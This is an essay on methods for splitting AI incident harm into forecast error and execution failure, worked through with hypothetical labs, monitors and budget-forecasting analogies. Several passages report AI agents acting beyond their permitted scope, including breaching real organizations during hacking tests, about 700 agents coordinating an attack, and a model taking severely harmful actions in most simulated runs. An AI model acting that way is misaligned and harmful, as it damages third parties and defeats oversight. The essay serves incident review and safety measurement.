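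Biewen (2013), in *Additive Decompositions with Interaction Effects*, describes an extreme case from East Germany after reunification in 1990. Unemployment rose drastically, and so did the income gap between people with jobs and people without. Applying the higher unemployment to the 1990 income structure hardly changes the income distribution, because the gap was still small then. The same rise in unemployment has a huge effect when applied to the later income structure.

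Correcting the forecast first assigns all 28 to execution. This order measures what a working monitor would have prevented given the agent's real behavior, so it suits a reviewer who is deciding what to repair. Correcting execution first assigns all 28 to the forecast. The execution variance is then the extra harm that anyone with the lab's beliefs should have expected from switching the monitor off. That is arguably the fairer measure of the engineer's mistake, since the engineer had no reason to expect 80 attempts.

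Reviewers should not add variances calculated in different orders. Keeping the monitor on would have prevented 32 harmful actions, and an agent that behaved as forecast would have prevented 35. These add up to 67, though only 40 occurred, because both figures include the same 28 actions.

One compromise is to average the two orders, which assigns 21 to the forecast and 18 to execution. This is a Shapley split, named after a game theory method for dividing a joint gain among players. *A Practitioner's Note on the Shapley-Owen-Shorrocks Decomposition* (Audoly, McGee and colleagues, 2025) explains that it is the only method with four properties: the parts add up to the total, the order of the factors doesn't matter, a factor that never makes a difference gets zero, and the parts scale and add in line with the outcome. With two factors, each gets half the interaction, so the forecast gets 7 +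 14 = 21 and execution gets 4 + 14 = 18.

Splitting the 28 equally is a convention, and no one could establish from the lab's logs that the forecast caused 14 of them. Biewen's main objection is that the averages hide how much of the outcome came from the factors acting together. Here, a reader who sees only "21 and 18" can't tell that most of the harm required both faults.

The split can also change when a reviewer lists the causes in more detail. Suppose the 80 attempts came from 400,000 runs at 2 attempts per 10,000, with usage four times the forecast and the attempt rate twice the forecast. If usage and attempt rate are separate factors, the average over all six possible orders assigns 16 to execution instead of 18, although the monitor's record and the total are unchanged. The reviewer can avoid this by grouping the forecast's inputs into one factor, which Audoly and colleagues' version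 of the method allows.

When the forecast is a product, as here, the reviewer can avoid the problem by reporting ratios. Attempts were 8 times the forecast and the share missed was 5 times the plan, and 8 × 5 = 40 in either order. These ratios are probably the clearest summary of such an incident, though they don't show how many harmful actions each repair would prevent.

Accountants haven't settled the matter either. Mitchell and Olsen call the choice behind their own formula "somewhat arbitrary". In their table of the hotel's results, they correct the size of the market first, but their text gives the effects of market size and share as about $81,000 and $140,000, which, apart from rounding, are the figures from the opposite order. In *Planning and operational variances.new format plz??*, a student, Thasneem (2014), asked an online forum which of two formulas was correct. A tutor replied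 that they give different answers and that the examiner accepts either.

By default, an incident reviewer should correct the forecast first, because that order matches the definitions of forecast error and execution failure. The reviewer should choose the order before seeing how it affects the result, then report the interaction and publish all four numbers (1, 5, 8 and 40) so that readers can work out any other split.

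### What the team could have known

A forecast error of 7 may not be the forecasters' fault. According to OpenTuition, a site for accounting students, a planning variance can come from an inaccurate original standard or from a change in conditions outside the manager's control. To separate these causes, the reviewer also needs the forecast that a competent team would have made with the information available at the time.

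Suppose that shortly before the quarter began, the lab ran an evaluation in which the agent made 3 harmful attempts per 10,000 tasks, but the safety team kept using an older rate of 1. The newer rate would have given a forecast of 100,000 × 0.0003 × 0.1 = 3. The rest of the increase came from a change to an outside web service, which nobody at the lab could have foreseen.

| | Harmful actions | Added at this step |
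|---|---|---|
| Original forecast | 1 | |
| Best forecast at the time | 3 | 2, avoidable forecast error |
| Forecast with full hindsight | 8 | 5, unavoidable forecast error |
| Actual | 40 | 32, execution failure |

The lab can deal with the avoidable part by making sure new evaluations reach whoever writes the forecast. More diligence wouldn't have removed the other 5, but the team could have allowed for surprises by forecasting a range or by choosing safeguards with some margin.

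Gee's doubts about measuring such a division apply less to a lab with dated evaluations, but the figure of 3 is still a reconstruction by someone who knows the outcome. If the lab had run ten evaluations of similar quality and nine had supported the older figure of 1, a competent team might well have kept it.

For forecasts that a team makes repeatedly, Morlidge's *How Good Is a "Good" Forecast?* offers a more mechanical test. It compares the forecaster's errors with those of a naive forecast, which repeats the last period's result. Suppose that results vary independently around a steady level with variance σ². A perfect forecaster would predict that level every time and still have a mean squared error of σ². The naive forecast has a mean squared error of 2σ² because it carries over the last period's noise, much as in Deming's funnel experiment. The best possible ratio of the forecaster's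 mean squared error to the naive forecast's is therefore 0.5 under these conditions, and a ratio above 1 means that repeating the last result would have been more accurate.

Morlidge tried this on sales forecasts from two companies, using average absolute errors, for which the ideal ratio is about 0.7. Forecasts beat that ratio for only 2% of 124 products at a consumer goods maker and 9% of 880 at a durable goods maker. About a quarter of the products at each company had forecasts that were worse than the naive ones.

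An AI lab will seldom have enough comparable quarters to calculate such a ratio. Its models also change every few months, so the level isn't steady. What Morlidge calls unavoidable error is pure noise, whereas the 5 in the table comes from a real change in the agent's behavior. The naive forecast is still a quick check. If the lab saw three harmful actions last quarter and forecast one for this quarter, somebody should be able to explain the expected drop.

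### Choosing the ex post standard

The division depends on the ex post standard, which is a judgment. aCOWtancy's *Advantages and limitations of Planning and Operational Variances* notes that a realistic standard may be hard to set, and that managers may find it too easy to blame every variance on bad planning. A companion page, aCOWtancy's *Revise an original budget*, recommends revising a standard only for events beyond the organization's control, and only if senior managers approve after trying to take an independent view. The decision should not depend on whether the revision helps or hurts anyone's results. An AI incident reviewer who relaxes the standard because attackers were unusually active should be just as ready to tighten it after a quarter with few attacks.

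The test of control works less well for AI. A lab trains its own agent, so it partly controls the attempt rate, yet its safety plan may have taken that rate as given. A better test is whether the plan treated a quantity as an assumption or a commitment. If staff ran the agent 400,000 times, the extra harm is forecast error if the plan assumed 100,000 runs, but execution failure if the plan capped usage at 100,000.

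In Gee's example for April, the product Fleur took longer to process than planned because of a design flaw that wasn't the fault of Araque's managers, so Gee built the longer time into the ex post standard. Fleur also used too much of one material because of an avoidable mistake in the product specification. Gee left that waste out, so it appeared as a loss against the standard.

Planning and operational variances can offset each other even when the standard is fair. Dunn's *Standard Costing* gives the example of an animal feed maker that overspent on labor by €1,547.50, although its labor cost €955 less than the original standard. Improvements to the plant had cut the labor that each ton should need, and a national pay award had raised wages. Together these changes lowered the fair standard by €2,502.50. The same problem arises with the coding agent whose forecast was 40 times too high while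 its monitor was off. Its ex post standard was 1/40 of a harmful action, so a planning variance of −0.975 canceled an operational variance of +0.975. A reviewer should report both variances even when they sum to zero.

Averages over a whole quarter can mislead too. Gee notes that the method treats every change in conditions as if it happened on the first day, and fixes this by splitting April in two when a price changes halfway through. For the second lab, suppose the agent made 5 of its 80 attempts in the first half of the quarter and 75 in the second, and that the monitor was off for one of the halves. If it was off in the first half, the lab should expect 5 + 7.5 = 12.5 harmful actions. If it was off in the second, the lab should expect 0.5 + 75 = 75.5. The ex post standard is 8 in both cases, so execution failure accounts for 4.5 harmful actions in the first case and 67.5 in the second.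 Gee worried about the cost of recalculating a budget after every change, but an AI lab with timestamped logs can do it with little work.

The monitor's catch rate causes the most trouble, because it looks like part of the plan and is often a forecast. The second lab planned to run a monitor, and it believed that the monitor would catch 90% of attempts. Running the monitor was a commitment, but the 90% was an assumption, perhaps from a test on much easier attempts. Depending on which of them failed, the same 80 attempts and 40 harmful actions can mean very different things:

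| Monitor off for | Caught when on | Ex post standard | Forecast error | Execution failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4/9 of runs | 90% | 8 | 7 | 32 |
| 3/8 of runs | 80% | 16 | 15 | 24 |
| No runs | 50% | 40 | 39 | 0 |

In the bottom row, everybody did what the plan required and the monitor wasn't good enough. A reviewer who compares the half of attempts that got through with the planned 10% will blame the operators for 32 harmful actions they couldn't have prevented. To avoid that mistake, the reviewer has to find out how long the monitor was on and how well it worked during that time. But if the plan also required the team to test the monitor every week and repair it whenever the catch rate fell below 90%, and the team skipped the tests, some or all of the harm in the bottom row is an execution failure.

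## Re-running the forecast with what actually happened

For the second lab, the reviewer calculated the ex post standard of 8 by putting the agent's actual attempt rate into the lab's own formula. Economists do much the same to find out why a forecast was wrong. *Forecasting with regression*, a section of a textbook by the statisticians Rob Hyndman and George Athanasopoulos, distinguishes two kinds of forecast. An ex ante forecast uses only what the forecaster knows in advance. An ex post forecast uses the same model with the true values of the inputs, once they are known.

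Suppose a power company expects a temperature of 5°C and predicts demand of 5,000 megawatts, using a model in which each degree of cold adds 100. The temperature turns out to be 0°C and demand is 5,600. With the right temperature the model gives 5,500, so 500 of the 600 missing megawatts came from the weather forecast and 100 from something else. In general,

actual − ex ante = (ex post − ex ante) + (actual − ex post),

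where the first bracket is the input error and the second is the residual.

An ex post forecast corrects the inputs but keeps the original reasoning, even if that reasoning was wrong. An ex post standard corrects both, so the gap between the two is the model error. For the second lab they were equal because its formula was sound. When a reviewer doesn't know whether the formula was sound, a re-run measures the input error but leaves any model error in the residual, mixed with execution failure and chance.

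### The steps and a worked example

1. Freeze the original method, including every constant in it.
2. Replace one assumed input with its actual value and recalculate.
3. Record the change, then replace the next input, keeping the earlier replacements.
4. Subtract the final result from the observed outcome and leave the difference as a residual.

A third hypothetical lab allows its agent to use only certain folders and websites. It forecasts how often the agent will go out of bounds:

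out-of-bounds actions = runs × rate per run × (reasoning budget ÷ usual budget).

The reasoning budget is the amount of text the model may write in its chain of thought before it acts. The lab expects to run the agent 200,000 times on the usual budget, with one out-of-bounds action per 10,000 runs, so it forecasts 20 such actions. Staff then run the agent 300,000 times on four times the usual budget, and it goes out of bounds 300 times.

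| Step | Runs | Rate per run | Out-of-bounds actions | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original forecast | 200,000 | 0.0001 | 20 | |
| Put in the actual runs | 300,000 | 0.0001 | 30 | +10 |
| Put in the actual reasoning budget | 300,000 | 0.0004 | 120 | +90 |
| Observed | 300,000 | 0.001 | 300 | +180 (residual) |

The input error is 100 and the residual is 180. (Replacing the budget first would assign 60 to the budget and 40 to the runs, for the reason given in the previous section, but the total would still be 100.)

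The observed count was 15 times the original forecast but only 2.5 times the ex post forecast, so there is less left to explain. Any one of several causes could still account for all of the remaining gap. A fourfold budget may multiply the rate by ten instead of four, which would be model error. The safety plan may have included a filter that blocks 60% of out-of-bounds actions, which the original rate assumed was on but somebody had left off. An unlucky batch of runs may also have all read the same misleading web page. These causes may have combined, so the reviewer needs other evidence, mainly an audit of the controls, to divide the remaining 180 among them.

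The first step is the easiest to get wrong. A reviewer who changes the base rate from 0.0001 to 0.00025 will get exactly 300 and no residual, but the match proves nothing because the new rate came from the outcome. Hyndman and Athanasopoulos allow an ex post forecast to use the true inputs, but not a model re-estimated on data from the forecast period. The second lab's attempt rate was a legitimate input because its reviewer could count attempts separately from the harmful actions the lab was forecasting.

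The reviewer can't add new terms to the formula either. If the third lab's formula had left out the reasoning budget, the re-run would have produced 30, with a residual of 270. That omission would have been a model error, even if the budget's importance was obvious after the incident.

Any range around a forecast also depends on the inputs. In *Forecasting*, another section of the textbook, Hyndman and Athanasopoulos note that prediction intervals from regression models ignore uncertainty about the inputs. If the third lab had forecast between 12 and 29 actions, that range would have applied only to 200,000 runs on the usual budget. An outcome of 120 would have been far outside it, but that would not have been a reason to doubt the formula.

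### How official budget forecasters do it

The Congressional Budget Office (CBO) projects the US federal budget assuming that laws will generally stay the same. When it updates a projection, it sorts the changes into three categories, defined in *The Budget and Economic Outlook* (2025). Legislative changes come from new laws, economic changes come from revisions to the economic forecast, and technical changes are all the others. Between June 2024 and January 2025, CBO lowered its projection of the ten-year deficit by $1.0 trillion. New laws added $0.3 trillion, a stronger economy subtracted $2.5 trillion, and technical changes, such as higher expected spending on Medicaid, a health program for people on low incomes, added $1.3 trillion.

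This exercise compares one forecast with the next, so it can't show whether either was right. But it records why the forecasters changed their minds, which is what Gee found missing from company budgets. An AI lab could keep the same kind of record whenever it revises a risk rating.

The legislative category resembles a change of plan. Congress has the authority to change the budget, and CBO doesn't try to predict what it will do. So CBO adds the estimated effects of laws passed since an old projection to that projection before comparing it with the outcome. If a lab's leadership approved a new use for an agent halfway through the quarter, a reviewer should likewise work out what the original method would have forecast for the new plan. Neither CBO nor the British system described below has a separate category for execution failure. If tax officials neglected to collect a tax, the missing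 money would be counted as a technical change.

The effect of a change of plan can be hard to isolate. In 2025, the US administration raised tariffs without new legislation. CBO doesn't try to predict such decisions, but it has always counted their effects as projection errors because they can be difficult to isolate (*The Accuracy of CBO's Budget Projections for Fiscal Year 2025*, CBO 2026). Customs duties brought in $195 billion, while CBO had projected $76 billion in June 2024. CBO therefore published its results both with and without customs duties. Its January 2025 projection of that year's deficit was $101 billion too high with the duties included and $13 billion too low without them. An AI incident reviewer who can't isolate the effect of an approved change should likewise publish both figures, since the choice between them may determine whether the forecast looks too pessimistic or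 too optimistic.

"Technical" can also be a misleading label. *The Budget and Economic Outlook* (Swagel, 2026), testimony by CBO's director to a Senate subcommittee, explains why the projected deficit for 2026 to 2035 rose from $21.8 trillion to $23.1 trillion. Legislative changes added $3.4 trillion, economic changes added $0.7 trillion and technical changes subtracted $2.7 trillion. The technical changes included the tariff increases, so it would be badly wrong to read that category as improvements in CBO's methods.

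CBO also divides the change by cause. The main tax and spending law of 2025 added $4.7 trillion, including its effects on the economy and on interest costs. That is more than the whole legislative category, because the category leaves out the law's effects on the economy. One decision at an AI lab can also change several inputs. A switch to a new model may raise the reasoning budget and attract more users, and a reviewer who lists only the inputs could miss that a single approval caused both changes.

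The Office for Budget Responsibility, Britain's official forecaster, applies a similar method to outcomes. Its *Forecast evaluation report* (2026) divides a miss into four parts where possible: policies announced after the forecast, changes in the economy, the reclassification of items into or out of the public sector, and the remainder, called "fiscal forecasting differences". The table shows the result for government receipts in the financial year 2024-25, in billions of pounds. A plus sign means receipts were higher than forecast for that reason.

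| | Forecast of March 2023 | Forecast of March 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Economy | +68 | +20 |
| Policy | −22 | +1 |
| Reclassification | −1 | −1 |
| Residual | −10 | −20 |
| Total miss | +35 | about 0 |

High inflation and pay raised tax receipts far above the 2023 forecast, and later tax cuts took back about a third of the gain. Receipts came within £0.4 billion of the 2024 forecast, on a total of £1,139 billion, because large errors offset each other. The forecasters had underestimated the economy, which alone would have put receipts £20 billion above the forecast, but other errors of about the same size, many of them in taxes on small companies and the self-employed, canceled this out. An AI lab can re-run its forecasts to look for offsetting errors like these.

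The policy row contains only each policy's estimated cost when it was announced. The cuts to National Insurance, a payroll tax, were expected to cost £19 billion that year, and if they cost more or less, the difference is in the residual. A reviewer of AI incidents faces the same problem when a lab adds a safeguard in the middle of a quarter and predicts that it will halve the incident rate. If the safeguard reduces the rate by less than that, the shortfall will also be in the residual.

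The residual contains several other kinds of error. The Office for Budget Responsibility goes through it tax by tax, and found that it had consistently underestimated a tax on insurance premiums, which points to a biased model. Departments' capital spending was £6.2 billion above the March 2023 forecast for reasons other than policy or reclassification. The forecast had allowed for imperfect execution, and the forecasters had probably expected departments to fall further short of their spending plans than they did. A safety forecast can also include such an allowance, for example by assuming that the monitor will be down for 2% of runs. That downtime still departs from a plan that requires the monitor to be on, but the forecast already accounts for it.

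### Inputs worth replacing in an AI forecast

The inputs most worth checking are the model version, the reasoning budget, the tools the agent could use, the mix of tasks, the number of users and the safeguard settings. Some are easy to replace with numbers from the logs, but others need new evaluations. If a lab tested its agent with a code editor and released it with a web browser as well, there may be no figure for the agent with a browser until someone reruns the original tests that way.

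The number of users matters partly because rare behavior may not show up in a small test. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) estimated the probability that each individual query would produce a particular bad behavior, such as help with making dangerous chemicals. The highest of these probabilities rose predictably as the number of queries grew, which allowed forecasts for up to a thousand times more queries than had been tested. Because the method takes the number of queries as an input, a reviewer can later rerun the forecast with the true number.

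A change in the mix of tasks can be just as important. Suppose the third lab had recorded separate rates for coding (0.00005) and web browsing (0.00055). With nine coding tasks for every browsing task, the average is the 0.0001 that it used. If browsing then rose to 40% of runs, the average would be 0.00025, and the re-run would give

300,000 × 0.00025 × 4 = 300.

The whole residual would be input error. If the lab had recorded only the average, the reviewer couldn't make this replacement and would count the harm from the new mix of tasks as model error.

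Replacing the model version requires a method that somebody can repeat with a different model. OpenAI has one for chatbots. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues took conversations from an earlier model's deployment, kept the opening of each one fixed and had the new model write the next response. OpenAI announced in June 2026, in *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment*, that it had started using this method in its safety reviews before release. According to a forum post also titled *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, the method correctly predicted whether a type of behavior would become more or less common 92% of the time in a study of GPT-5.4. That figure covers only behaviors whose rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5. A re-run also needs the size of the change, which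 is harder to predict than the direction.

OpenAI tried the same approach on about 100,000 conversations from the WildChat dataset. Five of its models each wrote a new final response, and one of the five, GPT-5 Thinking, also graded all the responses for 19 kinds of misbehavior. The researchers then compared the results with estimated rates in real use. A sample of that size has a 95% chance of containing at least one example of a behavior that occurs in 0.003% of responses. The third lab assumed a rate of 0.01%, so a sample this large would usually contain about ten cases.

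This method would make a true ex post forecast possible. After release, a reviewer could feed in the openings of real conversations with the new model and leave everything else unchanged. If the predicted rate matched the observed one, the old conversations had been a poor guide to how people would use the model. If it didn't, the reviewer would suspect the method, perhaps because the grader missed things or because a single response is too short to show the problem. The system OpenAI released might also have differed from the model it tested.

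### When a re-run misleads

If an engineer switched the filter off without permission, running the formula with "filter off" would count the execution failure as input error. The reviewer should keep the planned setting in the formula and leave the extra harm in the residual until the audit.

The same mistake is harder to spot when poor execution changes an input indirectly. Suppose the third lab's 100,000 extra runs were automatic restarts caused by a botched software update, but looked like ordinary usage in the logs. If the reviewer keeps the runs at 200,000 and corrects only the reasoning budget, the re-run gives 80, so input error accounts for 60 and execution failure for the other 40. The reviewer therefore has to ask why each input changed as well as by how much.

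Forecasts often have no written model to re-run. The Office for Budget Responsibility couldn't fully break down the errors in its July 2020 pandemic scenario by cause, because it had no "ready reckoners" (rules for how far a forecast moves when one input changes) consistent with that scenario. Even for its later forecasts, it sometimes had to use a rough assumption that receipts grow 1.1% for every 1% of growth in the cash value of the economy.

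An AI lab can prepare for this by publishing a few such rules with its forecast. CBO (2026) did something similar in April, estimating that four alternative economic scenarios would each add between $166 billion and $379 billion to a projected ten-year deficit of $24.4 trillion. Using such figures takes less work than a full re-run, but each covers only one change. For the third lab, the rules would be that 50% more runs add 10 actions and a fourfold budget adds 60. Adding both to the original 20 gives 90, but the formula gives 120 because the extra runs also had the larger budget.

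If the forecast was only a word such as "low", the result of a re-run depends on the formula the reviewer invents for it. For example, a reviewer who assumed that the rate grows with the square root of the reasoning budget would get a re-run forecast of 60 for the third lab, an input error of 40 and a residual of 240. These figures may help the reviewer decide what to investigate, but the reviewer can't present them as the team's own forecast error.

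Correcting an input can also count the same mistake twice. After the Office for Budget Responsibility made its 2023 and 2024 forecasts, statisticians revised the size of Britain's economy upward, especially for 2021 and 2022. The tax collected in those years hadn't changed, so each pound of economic activity had produced less tax than the forecasters believed. Putting the larger economy into the old model would therefore have overestimated tax revenue.

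AI logs can cause the same problem. Suppose a lab calculated its rate of 0.0001 from 10 out-of-bounds actions in 100,000 logged runs, and forecast 20 actions from 200,000 runs. The log later shows 200,000 runs, but the reviewer discovers that it missed a third of all runs in both periods, and corrects the figure to 300,000. Changing only the number of runs raises the forecast to 30. The rate needs correcting too, because the 10 earlier actions came from 150,000 runs. At that rate, 300,000 runs give 20 actions, which is what the lab originally forecast.

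## What one incident, or a handful, can show about a probability

After a re-run, part of the residual may still be luck, which is hardest to rule out when the forecast probability was small and only one incident has happened. Suppose a lab forecasts a 1% chance of a serious incident each quarter and then has one. A lab that makes 100 independent forecasts of 1%, all correct, still has a 63% chance of at least one incident (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰). Reviewers will investigate the forecast that preceded the incident and probably never look at the other 99.

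The incident is still evidence against the 1% forecast. It would have been ten times as likely if the true chance had been 10%, so it multiplies the odds of 10% against 1% by ten. A reviewer who had thought the 1% forecast 20 times as credible as a 10% one should now think it only twice as credible. A quiet quarter moves the odds back by a factor of 1.1 (0.99 / 0.90), so it takes about 24 of them, or six years, to cancel the effect of one incident.

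### Comparing three explanations

Bayes' rule extends this reasoning to more than two explanations. The reviewer multiplies each explanation's prior probability (its credibility before the incident) by the chance of the incident if that explanation is true. The reviewer then divides each product by the sum of the products to get the posterior probabilities.

Suppose a lab expected 0.1 incidents a year and then had one. The forecast may have been sound and the lab unlucky. The forecast may have been wrong, with a true rate of 1 a year. Or the lab may not have followed its safety plan, which raised the rate to 1 a year. If incidents happen independently at an average rate of λ a year, the Poisson distribution gives the chance of exactly *k* in one year as λᵏe^(−λ)/*k*!. The chance of at least one is therefore 1 − e^(−λ).

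| Explanation | Incidents a year | Prior | Chance of at least one | Prior × chance | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forecast sound, bad luck | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.095 | 0.057 | 0.18 |
| Forecast wrong | 1 | 0.2 | 0.632 | 0.126 | 0.41 |
| Plan not followed | 1 | 0.2 | 0.632 | 0.126 | 0.41 |

A year with at least one incident lowers the probability of bad luck from 60% to 18%, but the other two explanations remain equally likely. More incidents wouldn't separate them, because both imply the same incident rate. After exactly three incidents in the year, the probability of bad luck would be 0.4%, and the other two explanations would be at 49.8% each.

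Counting incidents can distinguish between explanations that predict different rates, but a wrong forecast is compatible with almost any rate, so counting can seldom rule one out. Evidence about the controls is much more useful. For example, a reviewer who searches the monitor's log for long gaps might have a 90% chance of finding one if the lab departed from the plan and a 5% chance if it didn't, since lost data can also leave gaps.

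| Explanation | Before the search | Gap found | No gap found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecast sound, bad luck | 0.18 | 0.02 | 0.29 |
| Forecast wrong | 0.41 | 0.05 | 0.64 |
| Plan not followed | 0.41 | 0.93 | 0.07 |

If there is no gap, a wrong forecast is still a little over twice as likely as bad luck, as it was before the search. The reviewer needs evidence about the agent's behavior, such as the number of near misses, to tell the two apart.

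The result also depends heavily on the priors. A reviewer who trusted the lab more, and started from 0.9, 0.05 and 0.05, would still favor bad luck after the incident, with a probability of 0.58. Reviewers should therefore publish their priors and base them on records where they can, such as how often past audits found the monitor off. They should also avoid counting the same evidence twice. Jurkovic and colleagues at METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk from misalignment was low, but they worked solely from Anthropic's report, so their agreement is not independent evidence.

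The three rows also leave out combinations of faults, including faults that cancel each other.

### Scoring many forecasts together

One outcome says little about a forecaster's skill, but a long series of forecasts can reveal it. The usual measure for yes-or-no events is the Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast probability *p* and the outcome *y*, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't:

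B = (1/N) Σ (*pₜ* − *yₜ*)².

A perfect forecaster has a Brier score of 0. A forecast of 1% followed by an incident scores 0.98, close to the worst possible score of 1. But if one incident occurs across 100 forecasts of 1%, the average score is 0.0099, and no other single probability repeated 100 times would have scored better.

In 1973 the meteorologist Allan Murphy split the score into three parts. Siegert, in *Simplifying and generalising Murphy's Brier score decomposition*, gives the formula as

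B = REL − RES + UNC, where

- REL (reliability) = Σ (*nₖ*/N)(*oₖ*/*nₖ* − *Pₖ*)²
- RES (resolution) = Σ (*nₖ*/N)(*oₖ*/*nₖ* − *ō*)²
- UNC (uncertainty) = *ō*(1 − *ō*).

Here *Pₖ* is one of the probabilities the forecaster used, *nₖ* is how many times they used it, *oₖ* is how many of those times the event happened, and *ō* is the overall frequency of the event. Suppose a lab has forecast the chance of an incident in the first quarter after each of 100 launches, and every forecast was either 5% or 20%.

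| Forecast | Launches | Incidents | Observed frequency |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 80 | 4 | 5% |
| 20% | 20 | 8 | 40% |
| All | 100 | 12 | 12% |

The 5% forecasts were exactly right on average, so only the 20% forecasts contribute to the reliability term:

- REL = 0.2 × (0.40 − 0.20)² = 0.008
- RES = 0.8 × (0.05 − 0.12)² + 0.2 × (0.40 − 0.12)² = 0.0196
- UNC = 0.12 × 0.88 = 0.1056
- B = 0.008 − 0.0196 + 0.1056 = 0.094.

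The reliability term measures how far the stated probabilities were from the observed frequencies, so a large value is bad despite the name. Resolution measures how well the forecaster separated risky launches from safe ones. Uncertainty depends only on how common incidents were. The weather forecasters Zhu and Ebert stress that it has nothing to do with the quality of the forecasts. A lab that said 12% before every launch would have scored 0.1056.

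Zhu and Ebert also explain that a forecaster can correct poor reliability statistically but can't correct poor resolution that way. If this lab had said 40% wherever it said 20%, its score would have improved to 0.086. But if it had given every launch the same number, nobody could have identified the dangerous launches by adjusting that number.

The decomposition needs many forecasts for each probability. With a single forecast, the observed frequency is either 0 or 1 and equals the overall frequency, so resolution and uncertainty are both zero and the whole score counts as unreliability. The same problem affects longer lists if the forecaster seldom repeats a number. When every forecast is different, "correcting" each one to its observed frequency reproduces the list of outcomes, which scores a perfect 0. Siegert warns of trouble whenever there are nearly as many distinct probabilities as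 forecasts. *Estimating reliability and resolution of probability forecasts* argues more generally that a decomposition based on a limited sample overestimates how well the forecaster could do after correction.

Rare events make matters worse. If a lab correctly forecasts a 1% chance of an incident for each of 100 launches, there is still a 26% chance of two or more incidents, so a reviewer who sees two can't conclude that the true frequency is 2%. That conclusion would take something like 20 incidents in 1,000 forecasts. The Brier score also barely penalizes a lab for treating rare incidents as impossible. If 10 of 1,000 launches lead to incidents, a lab that always forecasts 1% scores 0.0099 and a lab that always forecasts 0% scores 0.0100. A logarithmic score, which Siegert's method can also split, gives an unlimited penalty to a 0% forecast for an event that then happens.

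The forecasts must also be comparable, but AI models change quickly. Siegert advises against using the long-run average as the benchmark when there is a trend. He applied a related score to 27 years of forecasts of European summer temperatures, which had been rising. The forecasts' resolution was 0.079°C against the long-run average but 0.043°C against a benchmark based on the previous year's temperature. If incidents are becoming more common, a lab's forecasters may look skilled merely because they noticed the trend.

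For an incident review, the most important thing the score leaves out is execution. In the invented table, the launches rated 20% had twice as many incidents as forecast, and the score counts the excess as forecast error. Suppose five of those 20 launches went ahead without the monitor that the forecast assumed, and all five led to incidents. The other 15 launches had three incidents, which is exactly 20%. The conditional forecast was right, and the lab had an execution problem. A reviewer can only see this if someone recorded whether the controls were on for each launch.

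### Searching old logs for more incidents

Few labs have hundreds of comparable forecasts, but most have millions of logs. After an incident is reported, a lab can search its logs to count similar incidents in a known number of runs. The best public example is Anthropic's search for hacking tests that had reached the internet. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reported three incidents in 141,006 runs, or about 2 per 100,000.

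A reviewer can put a 95% interval around that rate by asking which averages would make a count of three surprising. If the expected number of incidents had been 0.62, there would have been only a 2.5% chance of three or more. If it had been 8.77, there would have been only a 2.5% chance of three or fewer. Dividing both by 141,006 gives a range of roughly 0.4 to 6 per 100,000, a fourteenfold spread. (The common shortcut, three plus or minus twice its square root, gives a negative lower limit and shouldn't be used for counts this small.)

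This interval accounts for chance but not for the choice of what to count. The three incidents involved six runs, because four runs of the same test attacked the same organization. Counting runs instead of incidents gives 4.3 per 100,000, with an interval of 1.6 to 9.3. That interval is narrower relative to the estimate, but this is misleading because it treats four attempts at one exercise as four separate pieces of evidence. The problem can be far larger. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 700 agents took part in the attack in the OpenAI and Hugging Face case after communicating on a shared message board. Because those agents did not act independently, a Poisson interval based on a count of 700 would be far too narrow.

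The news site BTW Media objects to calculating any rate from Anthropic's figures, arguing that 141,006 is the scope of a review and that the runs differed in model, benchmark, configuration and date. The objection is right if the rate is used for prediction. If all three incidents had come from 1,000 wrongly configured runs, the rate among those would have been 300 per 100,000, and the overall average of 2 per 100,000 would describe neither those runs nor the rest. But the average can still describe the past, and it shows at least that such breaches were not routine in Anthropic's tests.

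### Two rates that can't be compared

The UK AI Security Institute's (AISI) *Incident Report* describes a hacking exercise in which agents took unsanctioned actions on the live internet in 10 of 122 runs, or 8.2%. AISI and Anthropic were measuring different things, so the two rates are not directly comparable, although AISI's is nearly 4,000 times Anthropic's.

| | Anthropic | AISI |
|---|---|---|
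| What counts | Gaining access to a real organization's systems | Acting beyond the scope of the test, even without success |
| Count | 3 incidents in 141,006 runs | 10 affected runs in 122 |
| Internet access | Open by mistake in some runs | Deliberately open |
| Tests | Many kinds of hacking test | One exercise on two simulated networks |

The headline rate also depends on which models AISI tested. Claude Mythos 5 had 9 affected runs in 43 (21%), OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had one in 35, and the other five models had none in 44. If AISI had left out Mythos 5, the headline rate would have been about 1%.

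AISI's 10 runs weren't independent either. Most of the activity came from one sustained effort by a single agent, which left accounts and files that later agents found and used. The usual interval for 10 in 122, about 4% to 15%, is therefore too narrow. A reviewer could reasonably count the same events as one incident, 10 affected runs or 19 actions.

A fair comparison of rates requires giving the models the same tasks and access and counting the same events. Anthropic later did something like this in a simulated hacking exercise, with 150 runs. Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82% of runs, compared with 31% for Claude Opus 5. Those figures are useful for ranking the models, though Anthropic cautions that an automated tester was trying to provoke misbehavior. Using them to forecast behavior in ordinary use would also require knowing how often such conditions occur there,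 and Anthropic says it doesn't know.

### Faults in the count

An incident rate depends on an accurate count, and incidents are easy to miss. The two affected organizations that Anthropic had reached by July 30 hadn't noticed the intrusions. Anthropic's staff missed a fourth incident in their first search and found it only in August, while gathering material for METR. A reviewer who had treated the original count of three as exact would have been wrong, though four incidents in more than 141,006 runs is at most 2.8 per 100,000, which is well within the original interval.

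Anthropic's wider search later found the same four incidents. That is reassuring but weak evidence that the search works, since a method that catches only half of incidents has a one in 16 chance of catching all four. A better test is to hide several dozen invented incidents in the logs and see how many the search finds. If it finds 80% of them, the reviewer can estimate the total number of real incidents by dividing the number found by 0.8, provided the invented incidents are as hard to spot as the real ones.

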